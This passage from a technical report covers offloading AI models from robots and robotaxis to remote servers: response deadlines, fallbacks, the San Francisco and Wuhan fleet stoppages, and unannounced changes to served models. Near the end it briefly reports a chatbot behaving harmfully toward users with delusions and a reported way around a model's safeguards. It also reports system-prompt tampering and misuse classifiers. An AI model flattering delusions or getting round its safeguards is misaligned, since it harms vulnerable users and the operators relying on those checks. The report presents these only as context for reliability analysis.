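2. The filter corrects the latest command, and the car will hold this command while it waits.
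3. The car looks up the deadline for its position and that command.
4. It estimates how long the server will take from the last few answers. If the estimate is within the deadline and at least one step is available, it sends the request. Otherwise it runs the networks on board.
5. If the answer arrives in time, the car uses it. If the deadline passes without an answer, the car runs the networks itself in the next step.

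The estimate in step 4 affects only energy use. If it is too optimistic, the car wastes energy on a request and then does the work on board, but it never waits past the deadline.

The guarantee therefore does not depend on how often messages are lost or whether the losses come in bursts. A complete link failure eliminates the car's energy savings but does not endanger the car, as long as its own computer can take over.

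### What the theorem and the test each show

Odema and colleagues proved that a car following these rules never enters the circle if their assumptions about the car and its surroundings hold. They also tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car drove along a 100-metre road with four pedestrians in its path, and a harder version shifted the pedestrians' positions at random. Each figure is the share of 35 runs that the car completed without a collision:

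| Set-up | Standard positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|
| On board, without the filter | 65.7% | 22.9% |
| On board, with the filter | 100% | 100% |
| EnergyShield with offloading, with the filter | 100% | 100% |

The filter prevented the collisions, even with offloading. The team repeated the test with three other driving policies and again saw no collisions with the filter on.

Without the theorem, 35 runs without a collision would be weak evidence of safety. A car that collided in 8% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 35 in a row without one. The theorem covers every possible run if its assumptions hold, but the test did little to check them. For example, the theorem assumes the car knows its exact position relative to the obstacle, and the test took this position directly from the simulator.

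EnergyShield cut the energy used by the neural networks by 24% when the car sent a new request as soon as it had an answer. The saving rose to 54% when the car waited for each deadline to expire before sending the next request, partly because it then updated its commands less often. Within 4 metres of an obstacle, the car saved almost nothing because it did nearly all its computing on board. On a fast link, the mode that waited for each deadline typically used 45% as much energy as on-board computing, but with 50 milliseconds of queueing at the server it used 93%.

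Even the longer deadlines were only about 80 to 100 milliseconds, in which a car at the target speed of 40 kilometres per hour travels about a metre. On the commercial 5G link that Mehmood and colleagues measured, the average round trip alone took 98 milliseconds. The first Gemini Robotics model, with its 250-millisecond delay, would have missed all of these deadlines. The formula is cautious because it uses the worst possible rate of change in the margin for the whole wait, so a tighter calculation could allow more offloading.

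### Other rules for using the server

*SEO* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) applies the same deadline to a car with several neural networks. The networks that supply the filter with information always run on board at full speed. The car may offload the others, or switch them off to save energy, until shortly before the deadline. A late answer from one of these can make the car drive worse, but it doesn't affect the information the filter receives.

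With the filter on, offloading saved 90% of the energy used by two object detectors on an empty road and 43% with four obstacles. These averages include only runs that the car completed without a collision, so they are not evidence of safety.

Another approach compares the traffic situation with the server's usual response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) uses a published set of rules for how much distance a car must keep, given how quickly it can respond. In the paper's simulations, 99% of responses took at most 0.319 seconds when the car planned its path on board and at most 0.450 seconds when a server planned it. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 1.8 metres in the extra 0.131 seconds.

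Their system separates three situations:

| Situation | Safe response time | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.450 s or more | Uses the server's plan |
| Guarded | At least 0.373 s but less than 0.450 s | Keeps using the server and starts its own planner at a low rate |
| Dangerous | Less than 0.373 s | Switches to its own planner and responds, for example by braking |

The 0.373-second limit is the on-board response time plus 0.054 seconds to switch over. Without the preparation in the guarded state, switching took 0.096 seconds.

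The team also made eight drives in real traffic with a private 5G network, while a second car deliberately created risky situations. The guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and allowed a prepared switch six times. In four other cases, the situation went directly from safe to dangerous, so the car had no time to prepare. The team had added 0.3 seconds to the response times to provoke more of these events, so the counts are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

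Dehler and colleagues accept that one answer in 100 will exceed the assumed response time. At ten answers a second, that is one every ten seconds. They argue that the next answer, a tenth of a second later, will very probably be on time. This is reasonable if slow answers are independent, but Guo and colleagues measured Wi-Fi stalls that delayed several answers in a row. The car can also switch back when it detects poor service, and its safety during a long stall depends on how quickly it does so. EnergyShield avoids this problem by limiting each wait.

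*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives a more general way to calculate the deadline. Before the system goes into use, the designer works out how fast h could fall at each value of the margin. The device's remaining time is how long h would take to reach its limit if it always fell that fast. In a car-following example, the device has 0.21 seconds at a margin of 1 metre and 0.72 seconds at 5 metres.

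The device checks its remaining time at regular intervals. If it checks every 20 milliseconds and a new command takes at most 100 milliseconds to arrive, the device requests one when 140 milliseconds remain. If no usable answer has arrived by the time 20 milliseconds remain, it switches to a fallback.

In simulation, a car using this method always kept its minimum distance, while cars using simpler methods that checked only the current distance did not. On a small processor, each check took 2 microseconds, compared with 121 for a method that simulated the car's future movement. But the car never used the fallback, and in most settings it never had to request a new command, so the simulation barely tested the waiting rule.

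### Position errors and moving people

Errors in measured distance make the deadline inaccurate. If the delivery robot overestimates its distance to the bin by 20 centimetres, its deadline will be 0.1 seconds too long. In the tests by Bricher and Müller, one method of locating people was wrong by up to 77 centimetres, which would add nearly 0.4 seconds. A designer can subtract the largest possible error from h before calculating the deadline, but for a neural network that processes camera images, that error may be unknown.

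EnergyShield's theorem also assumes the obstacle stays still. Suppose a person is 3 metres away and walking towards the delivery robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot needs 1 metre and one second to stop, and the person covers 1.6 metres in that second, which leaves a margin of 0.4 metres. The two are approaching each other at 3.6 metres per second, so the deadline is 0.11 seconds, compared with one second for a bin at the same distance.

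To save energy, EnergyShield lets the car stop processing its camera images on board until the deadline is near. If a child steps into the road just after the car sends a request, the car may not react until the answer arrives or the deadline passes. SEO avoids this problem because the networks that supply its filter keep running. Malik's method also takes a new measurement at every check, although its guarantee still needs a limit on how fast the margin can shrink.

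When there are several obstacles, the device has to use the shortest of their deadlines. Malik proves that this is sound if a single controller satisfies all the safety conditions at once. In a narrow passage, steering away from one person may mean steering towards another, so the designer has to check that such a controller exists.

### When the model is too large for the device

EnergyShield assumes that the car's own computer can run all the networks within one step. In the test, running the main network on board took about 16 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond step. Using the server saved energy, but the car could have driven without the server.

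A device with a slower computer has less time to wait. If it needs time C to compute its own answer, it must start that long before the deadline, so

longest wait for the server = response deadline − C

In the calculations by Jiang and colleagues, C is about half a second for a model with 16.7 billion parameters. The delivery robot could then wait half a second for the server's answer when 3 metres from the bin. At 2 metres, where its deadline is half a second, it couldn't wait at all and would have to start its own computation whenever it sent a request, which would remove most of the energy saving. Their model with 81 billion parameters did not fit in the robot computer's memory, so C would have no value and the rule could not work.

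Research on offloaded driving often makes the same assumption. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (2026), from the group behind the guarded state, describes a system that, when it detects a safety problem, ends all remote services and starts their on-board versions. The paper assumes that these versions can handle every driving situation.

The car could avoid a collision without a full substitute for the large network. EnergyShield's filter corrects any command, whatever produced it, so a much simpler on-board controller could keep the car out of the circle. The car would still need its own measurement of where the obstacle is. The large network matters for what the barrier function leaves out, such as staying in the right lane or obeying a traffic light. A smaller on-board policy, like the one Cao and colleagues used, could take over some of those tasks, but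 the developers would have to show that it performs them safely.

Another option is a fallback that needs no large model, such as stopping. Malik's theorem allows this only if the designer verifies in advance that the fallback is safe from every state in which the device might switch to it. This may be easy for a robot on an empty factory floor, but it is much harder for a car in fast traffic.

*ChunkVLA-AM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm intended to collect finished parts from 3D printers. The arm's computer has no graphics processor and no on-board substitute for the model, which has 7 billion parameters and runs on a remote server. For each image, the server returns eight movements, and the arm carries them out before it takes the next image.

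The arm's computer rejects a movement if it would leave the permitted workspace, go too close to the build plate or exceed 5 millimetres in any direction. It also rejects answers that are late or out of date. It then discards the rest of the chunk and either requests a new one or stops.

These checks limit the damage from one wrong answer. With eight movements of at most 5 millimetres, the arm can travel up to 4 centimetres in any one direction between images. But none of the checks detects a hand inside the workspace. Liu and colleagues state that the limits on movement "should not be interpreted as safety guarantees" and that safety also depends on contact monitoring and an emergency stop. The arm succeeded in 39 of 42 trials. In the other three, it released the object too high and the object fell over. The workspace and step limits would not prevent this, because the arm can release an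 object too high without exceeding them.

### When the filter depends on remote perception

A filter on the device gives little protection if it relies on the server for information about the surroundings, because it then has the same weakness as a check on the server. The delivery robot's filter may take less than a millisecond to check a command, but if the server located the bin 0.25 seconds ago, the robot will still brake half a metre too late.

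*Your Model Already Knows* shows how much outdated information can matter. The experiment used a simulated arm and obstacles that moved for 1.5 seconds. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the arm hit something it should have avoided in

- 76% of runs without a filter
- 71% with a filter that located the obstacle once, at the start
- 27% with a filter that located every object again at each step

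The simulator gave the obstacle's exact position to the filter that located it only once, so that filter failed mainly because the obstacle moved afterwards. A server would normally update the position more often, but if the link failed, the filter would also be left with the last known position.

SEO solves this by keeping on board everything the filter needs, such as radar that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) similarly separates a learned model from a fixed program. The model predicts which of several possible actions would make progress or cause a collision. The program then removes any action that breaks the robot's physical limits or conflicts with its map of free space. The model can change only the order of the permitted actions, so a developer could run it on a server without weakening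 the fixed rules.

In their simulation, the learned model still failed to predict 14% of collisions, which is a good reason not to let it make the final decision. The fixed program has limits too, since Zhong and colleagues exclude blind spots, unexpected loads and soft obstacles from their guarantee.

Distance sensors are enough to enforce a rule such as "stay half a metre away from everything", but not one such as "do not touch the glass". *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that accepts rules like the second in ordinary language. It uses the vision-language part of π0.5, a successor to the π0 model, to interpret the rule and the camera images. A robot whose main model is too large to run on board may therefore have to offload this filter too, and would then need a simpler one on board for when the connection fails.

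## What happens when the connection is gone

A stored plan or an on-board filter can cover a gap of a second or so. If the link stays down for a minute, or the server never responds, the device has to operate on its own until the connection returns or someone collects it. Its behavior during this time is called its *fallback*. The available fallbacks depend on how much of the system runs on board, and a fallback's safety also depends on where the device is at the time.

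### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What the device must still do alone | Example for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with a smaller local model | Perceive, plan and act | Finish the trip at a lower speed |
| Finish the present manoeuvre | Perceive and act for a few seconds | Reach the far kerb, then stop |
| Pull over | Find a safe place and get there | Move to the edge of the pavement |
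| Stop in place | Brake | Stop where it is |

Continuing with a smaller model disrupts the trip least, but there is little evidence that it works for long. In Cao and colleagues' tests, for example, the small on-board policy never had to work alone for minutes at a time. A cautious designer would let the local model handle only low speeds and familiar routes, and keep a simpler fallback ready.

Finishing a manoeuvre matters when the device is somewhere it shouldn't stay. Suppose the delivery robot is crossing a road 8 metres wide, which takes it four seconds at full speed. If the link fails halfway, stopping would leave it in front of traffic. A stored plan could take it to the far kerb, but this would be unsafe if a car turned into the road after the plan arrived. The robot should therefore leave the kerb only if it can detect cars by itself for the full four seconds.

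Pulling over takes longer and requires more skill. A car travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, 500 metres from the next exit, has to drive for about 23 seconds without remote help and may have to change lanes on the way.

Stopping in place requires only working brakes, so it is a good last resort when almost everything else has failed. It becomes a problem when it is the only fallback, or when the designer uses it for faults that leave the device capable of a better response.

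### Where stopping is safe

A delivery robot that stops on a wide pavement can stay there for hours without hurting anyone, but a car that stops in a traffic lane relies on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour and about 75 metres from 80. Stopping in the lane is therefore a serious hazard on a fast road at night, even though it is only a nuisance on a slow street.

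A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If it loses power to its motors, it falls, possibly onto someone. Its balance controller therefore has to run on board, and a suitable fallback is for the robot to stand still or lower itself to the ground.

A drone can hover, but hovering drains the battery. Drone operators therefore choose a lost-link procedure before take-off. For small drones, a common one is:

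1. Hover for a few seconds in case the signal returns.
2. Climb to a preset height above nearby obstacles.
3. Fly back to the launch point by satellite navigation.
4. Land.

If the battery is too low for the return flight, the drone lands where it is. The procedure needs no pilot or large model, but it needs reserve battery power. A drone 2 kilometres away that flies at 10 metres per second takes 200 seconds to get back, or 400 seconds against a headwind of 5 metres per second. The procedure can also fail if the preset height is lower than a nearby building or if the drone also loses its satellite signal.

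Operators of large drones usually tell air traffic controllers in advance what the aircraft will do if it loses its link, so the controllers can keep other aircraft away, but drivers on a city street aren't told in advance where a robotaxi will stop if it loses its connection.

### What robotaxi companies say their cars do

Robotaxis normally carry a complete driving system on board and use the link mainly to get advice from staff. In principle, then, they can use any of the four fallbacks. In early 2026, Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, and six robotaxi and self-driving companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about remote assistance. Five of the seven described what their vehicles do when staff don't respond or the link fails:

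| Company | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop |
| Nuro | Comes to a "safe state" automatically |
| Waymo | Keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | Can operate fully without the link, and can pull over by itself |

May Mobility withheld its fallback plans as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question about them. The five descriptions cover what the companies intended, but no company supplied test results.

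Motional wrote that its cars can operate safely when communications are poor, but that it brings them to a safe state after they lose their connection, as a precaution and to keep track of its fleet. A car that could have driven on may therefore stop. This is reasonable for one car, but if a hundred cars lose their connection together, the policy stops all of them.

Some tools for moving a stopped car also need the connection, so they would not help a car that had lost it. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, though the company had never used it outside training.

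### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) set out the sequence of events:

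| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | First signals go dark, with no notable problems for several hours |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park cars or recall them to depots |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

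A car that has asked staff for confirmation waits until they reply. As replies slowed, some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. These cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is for stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had to move two.

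Even so, SFCTA reports that at least three badly placed cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The telephone line for reporting such problems was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited 53 minutes on hold.

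In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested that the wireless links might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have handled a flood of requests badly. Waymo's accounts fit the last explanation, since they describe a backlog of requests and mention no lost connections. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that governments need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

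This would also explain why the fallback for a lost connection didn't clear the intersections. Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that a car looks for a safe place to pull over if it cannot keep a stable connection. During the blackout, the cars apparently had a connection but no answer, so they kept waiting. With a response deadline, a car would treat both cases the same way, moving to its next fallback if no answer came within, say, a minute. But a car at the front of a queue may have to cross the intersection before it can pull over, and it requested help with that crossing. A deadline is therefore useful only if the on-board system can carry out the next fallback without remote help.

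Waymo introduced its confirmation checks during its early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages. After the blackout, the company added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said Waymo responded well once the city told it about the problems but needed to be more proactive (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

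A car that asks less often has to rely more on its own judgement. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. Mack Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over how they handled manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes. Nothing links that recall to the changes made after the blackout, but cars will need to handle manually controlled intersections in the next one.

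### How a queue gets out of hand

Remote assistance can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars share 20 staff and each request takes 30 seconds. The staff can then answer at most 40 requests a minute.

On a normal day, each car makes one request an hour. Together, the cars make about 13 requests a minute, a third of what the staff can handle, so there is almost no wait.

In a blackout, each car makes a request after every five minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 160 requests a minute, four times the staff's capacity. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests. It settles as follows:

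1. The staff answer 40 requests a minute.
2. With 800 cars, each car gets an answer every 800/40 = 20 minutes.
3. It spends 5 of those minutes driving and half a minute receiving help.
4. It spends the other 14.5 minutes waiting.

Each car therefore drives only a quarter of the time. At any moment, about 200 cars are moving and about 600 are standing still.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars standing still |
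|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Almost none | 7 |
| 30 minutes | Under a second | 13 |
| 15 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 600 |

Waiting times hardly rise until there is about one request every 20 minutes, so a company that watched only those times would get little warning. Tracking how many of its staff are busy would work better. The San Francisco timeline fits this pattern, with several quiet hours followed by a sharp deterioration, although traffic and darkness may also have played a part.

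The invented fleet has 40 cars for each member of staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or 43 cars each. Those figures cover the whole company and date from two months after the blackout. Waymo has not published how often its cars made requests on the evening of the blackout, so the example cannot show how long they really waited.

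Hiring a few more people would hardly help. With 22 staff instead of 20, the average wait in the blackout would fall only from 14.5 to 12.7 minutes, and eliminating the queue would take at least 73 staff. Taking cars off the road is much quicker. If 600 of the 800 cars parked, the 20 staff could serve the other 200 with only short waits. About 180 cars would be driving at any moment, nearly as many as before the others parked, and 600 fewer would be standing in traffic. Waymo did something like this when it suspended rides at 5:55 pm. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. A company has to do this early, because a car already stuck at an intersection can't easily park.

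Delays also depend on how software manages the queue. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before staff answer. If those requests stayed in the queue, staff would waste time on cars that had already left. Smith warns that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause even longer delays than the shortage of staff would. A stationary car may also add to the queue if the robotaxis behind it need advice on getting past.

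### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026) said 100 or more vehicles had stopped. A later account, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100, on main roads that included two of the city's ring roads.

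One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when the car stopped abruptly. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that a 20-minute journey took Lu nearly two hours. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

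One other passenger pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within seconds and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system kept cutting off another passenger's emergency calls, and that the passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

Police said nobody was hurt. But Wang describes videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended, and 凤凰网科技 reports several such collisions, so the lack of injuries was partly luck.

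Press accounts mostly attribute the stoppage to a lost connection. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. The analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought either was possible. By July, 凤凰网科技 was reporting as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were.

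Officials have given no explanation beyond a "system failure". On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings, but FintecDaily reported in early September that the cause was still not public. A lost connection is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. A faulty update or a wrong command from a working server could also have stopped many cars at once, and an on-board fallback designed for when the server stops responding might not protect against either.

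Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. In April, China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, which also affected Apollo Go's competitors. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies also halted expansion and new test projects, and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The authorities lifted the suspension in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

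In August, Apollo Go reopened in three Wuhan districts away from the busy centre, though some users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. That month it also changed its terms for riders. The terms now list network failures and lost communications among the risks that a passenger accepts, but they do not bind other drivers, who may come up behind a stopped robotaxi.

### Does a stop in a traffic lane count?

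Part of the argument about both events concerns the term *minimal risk condition*, the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A level 3 system can rely on a person to take over, but a level 4 system, which Waymo and Baidu claim to have, must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

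Smith wrote in *Comparing Robotaxis* (2025), before either failure, that a company's claim to level 4 depends on what its car does while it waits for remote help. The claim holds if the car keeps driving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, for which the standard example has always been a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside traffic. If the car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith argues that level 3 is the better description, because the car then needs a person to get it out of danger.

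After the San Francisco blackout, Smith repeated a proposal to add a "floor" to the definition, a minimum that any such state must meet. Without one, a company can apply the term very broadly. Motional, for example, wrote that if staff cannot solve a problem remotely, the car "remains in a minimum risk condition" until someone arrives. It did not say that the car must be out of traffic.

People in the industry defend stopping as a deliberate safety measure. FintecDaily quotes insiders who thought the Wuhan cars had probably run a safety self-check and stopped as intended. They compared this with how Waymo's cars behaved in San Francisco, and said the law requires that behaviour of level 4 vehicles. Waymo told the commission that its cars wait to avoid entering an intersection inappropriately. There is a good argument for stopping, because a car that has misread its surroundings could kill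 someone if it moves, and pulling over requires the perception that may have failed.

That argument is convincing when a car's sensors or on-board computer have failed, but much weaker when only the link has failed, because the car can still sense its surroundings and steer. Aurora, Waymo and Zoox all state that their vehicles can get out of traffic without remote help, so the industry should be able to meet a rule requiring this. A legal duty to reach a minimal risk condition doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about whether a stop in a live lane counts as one.

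San Francisco is a harder case, because the cars could see but their software still requested confirmation. Smith's comparison with a human driver is useful here if it includes how long the car waits, since a careful driver might well pause at a dark traffic signal for ten seconds but not for fifteen minutes.

### Failures that a whole fleet shares

A stop that is acceptable for one car can be dangerous when many cars stop at once. Suppose each of the 800 cars in the hypothetical fleet loses its connection once every 1,000 hours and stops for ten minutes.

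Suppose each of a city's 800 cars loses its connection once in 1,000 hours and stops for ten minutes. If the faults are separate and happen at random times, there is usually no stopped car in the city, and five or more are stopped at once for only about ten seconds a year. If all the losses come from one shared server, each car's individual record looks the same, but all 800 stop together about once every six weeks.

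A safety test on one car would give the same result for both fleets. Traffic can flow around one stationary car, and a crew can soon collect it. Hundreds of stationary cars block the crews, the emergency services and one another. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Software that treats each car separately may not be able to work out that order. Analysts told TechNode that the "safe stop" in Wuhan may not have allowed for the effect of a mass failure on traffic.

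Pulling over is better but also has limits. At 7 metres per car, 600 cars need more than 4 kilometres of free kerb, which a city centre may not have. Collecting the cars is also slow. Ten crews that each took half an hour per car would need five hours to clear 100 cars.

Reconnection can cause a second jam. If all 800 cars reconnect at once and each sends one question to the 20 staff, the last car waits about 20 minutes. The company could avoid this by letting the cars on the fastest roads reconnect first, or by having cars pull over before they send any questions.

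Spare capacity helps only if the event that makes it necessary doesn't also use it up. Waymo has four remote assistance centres and reassigns work if one goes down. That protects against a power cut at one centre, but not against a surge of requests from the cars, which reaches all four. If four equal centres are each more than 75% busy, losing any one overloads the other three. Dividing a fleet between separate servers and phone networks limits how many cars a single fault can stop, provided the servers don't all receive the same faulty update on the same day.

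Smith and another scholar, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews together. For a robotaxi company, that would include simulating what happens when every car in a district loses its connection at rush hour, and limiting the number of cars there to what the streets could handle if that happened.

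## When the model on the server changes

A device can lose its safety guarantee while its connection works perfectly, because the server's operator can change what answers its requests. Nothing on board has to change for this to happen:

| What changes on the server | What the device then receives |
|---|---|
| Weights | Answers from a retrained model |
| System prompt | Answers from the same model under different standing instructions |
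| Numerical precision | Answers computed with coarser rounding |
| Batch size | Small differences that depend on other users' requests |
| Hardware or compiler | The same model's answers, with new rounding or new bugs |
| Routing | Answers from another model |
| Safeguards | A refusal, or a weaker model's answer, for some requests |
| Retirement of a version | No answer, or an answer from its successor |

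### Documented changes

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Changes in both models varied by task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what random guessing would achieve, but it got better at questions that require several steps. GPT-3.5 got better at the prime number task.

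Those versions had different dates, but a model can also change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they repeated a test two months later under the same model name, the behaviour had completely reversed. They also found that GPT-4o behaved harmfully nearly twice as much through the programming interface for developers as in the chat app, although OpenAI offers the version they tested through that interface for evaluating the app's behaviour. Each set-up had only 14 conversations, but the difference suggests that tests run through one interface may not show how a model will behave when deployed through another.

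Changing a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every request, takes only a text edit. On three occasions in 2025, Grok, the social network X's chatbot, answered users under an altered system prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that Grok's developer blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

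Faults in the serving system can unintentionally change a model's answers. In August and September 2025, three bugs overlapped at Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on three types of chip. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted answers for up to nine days, and a compiler bug affected another model for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding to its list of affected models on 12 September.

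A server's answers to identical requests can also vary when everything works. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The size of a batch can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, concluded that varying load is the main reason identical requests get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs and an overhead of about 34% for making outputs repeatable.

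Most of these differences are harmless, but if "turn left" and "turn right" score almost equally, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. Tests on an idle server may therefore miss some of the answers that a robot will get when the server is busy.

Operators can also pass requests to another company's model. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of sending nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presenting the answers as its own. Moonshot declined to comment, and the accusation comes from a competitor. If the accusation is true, the brand that customers see and the model that answers them can belong to different companies (林承志, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*).

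### Safeguards and sudden withdrawal

Anthropic discloses one kind of rerouting. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier flags a request, such as one about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

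Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because of a reported way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions 18 days after the withdrawal. Any device that relied on Fable 5 would have had to use its fallback or a substitute model during that time.

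Fable 5 returned under the same name but with a stricter classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, describes a small test in which 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8 instead. The test scored those tasks as zero, so the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, even though Fable 5 itself may have been as good at debugging as before.

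### How often models change without notice

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months in 2025. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token, or word fragment, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities fluctuate slightly, the team compared their averages over 24 requests with those over the previous 24, and reported a change when the two differed sharply.

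The study found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur randomly at that rate, an endpoint has about a 42% chance of going a year without one. The rate ranged from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models. Thirty-four of the 37 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so published weights do not guarantee that a hosting company serves them unaltered.

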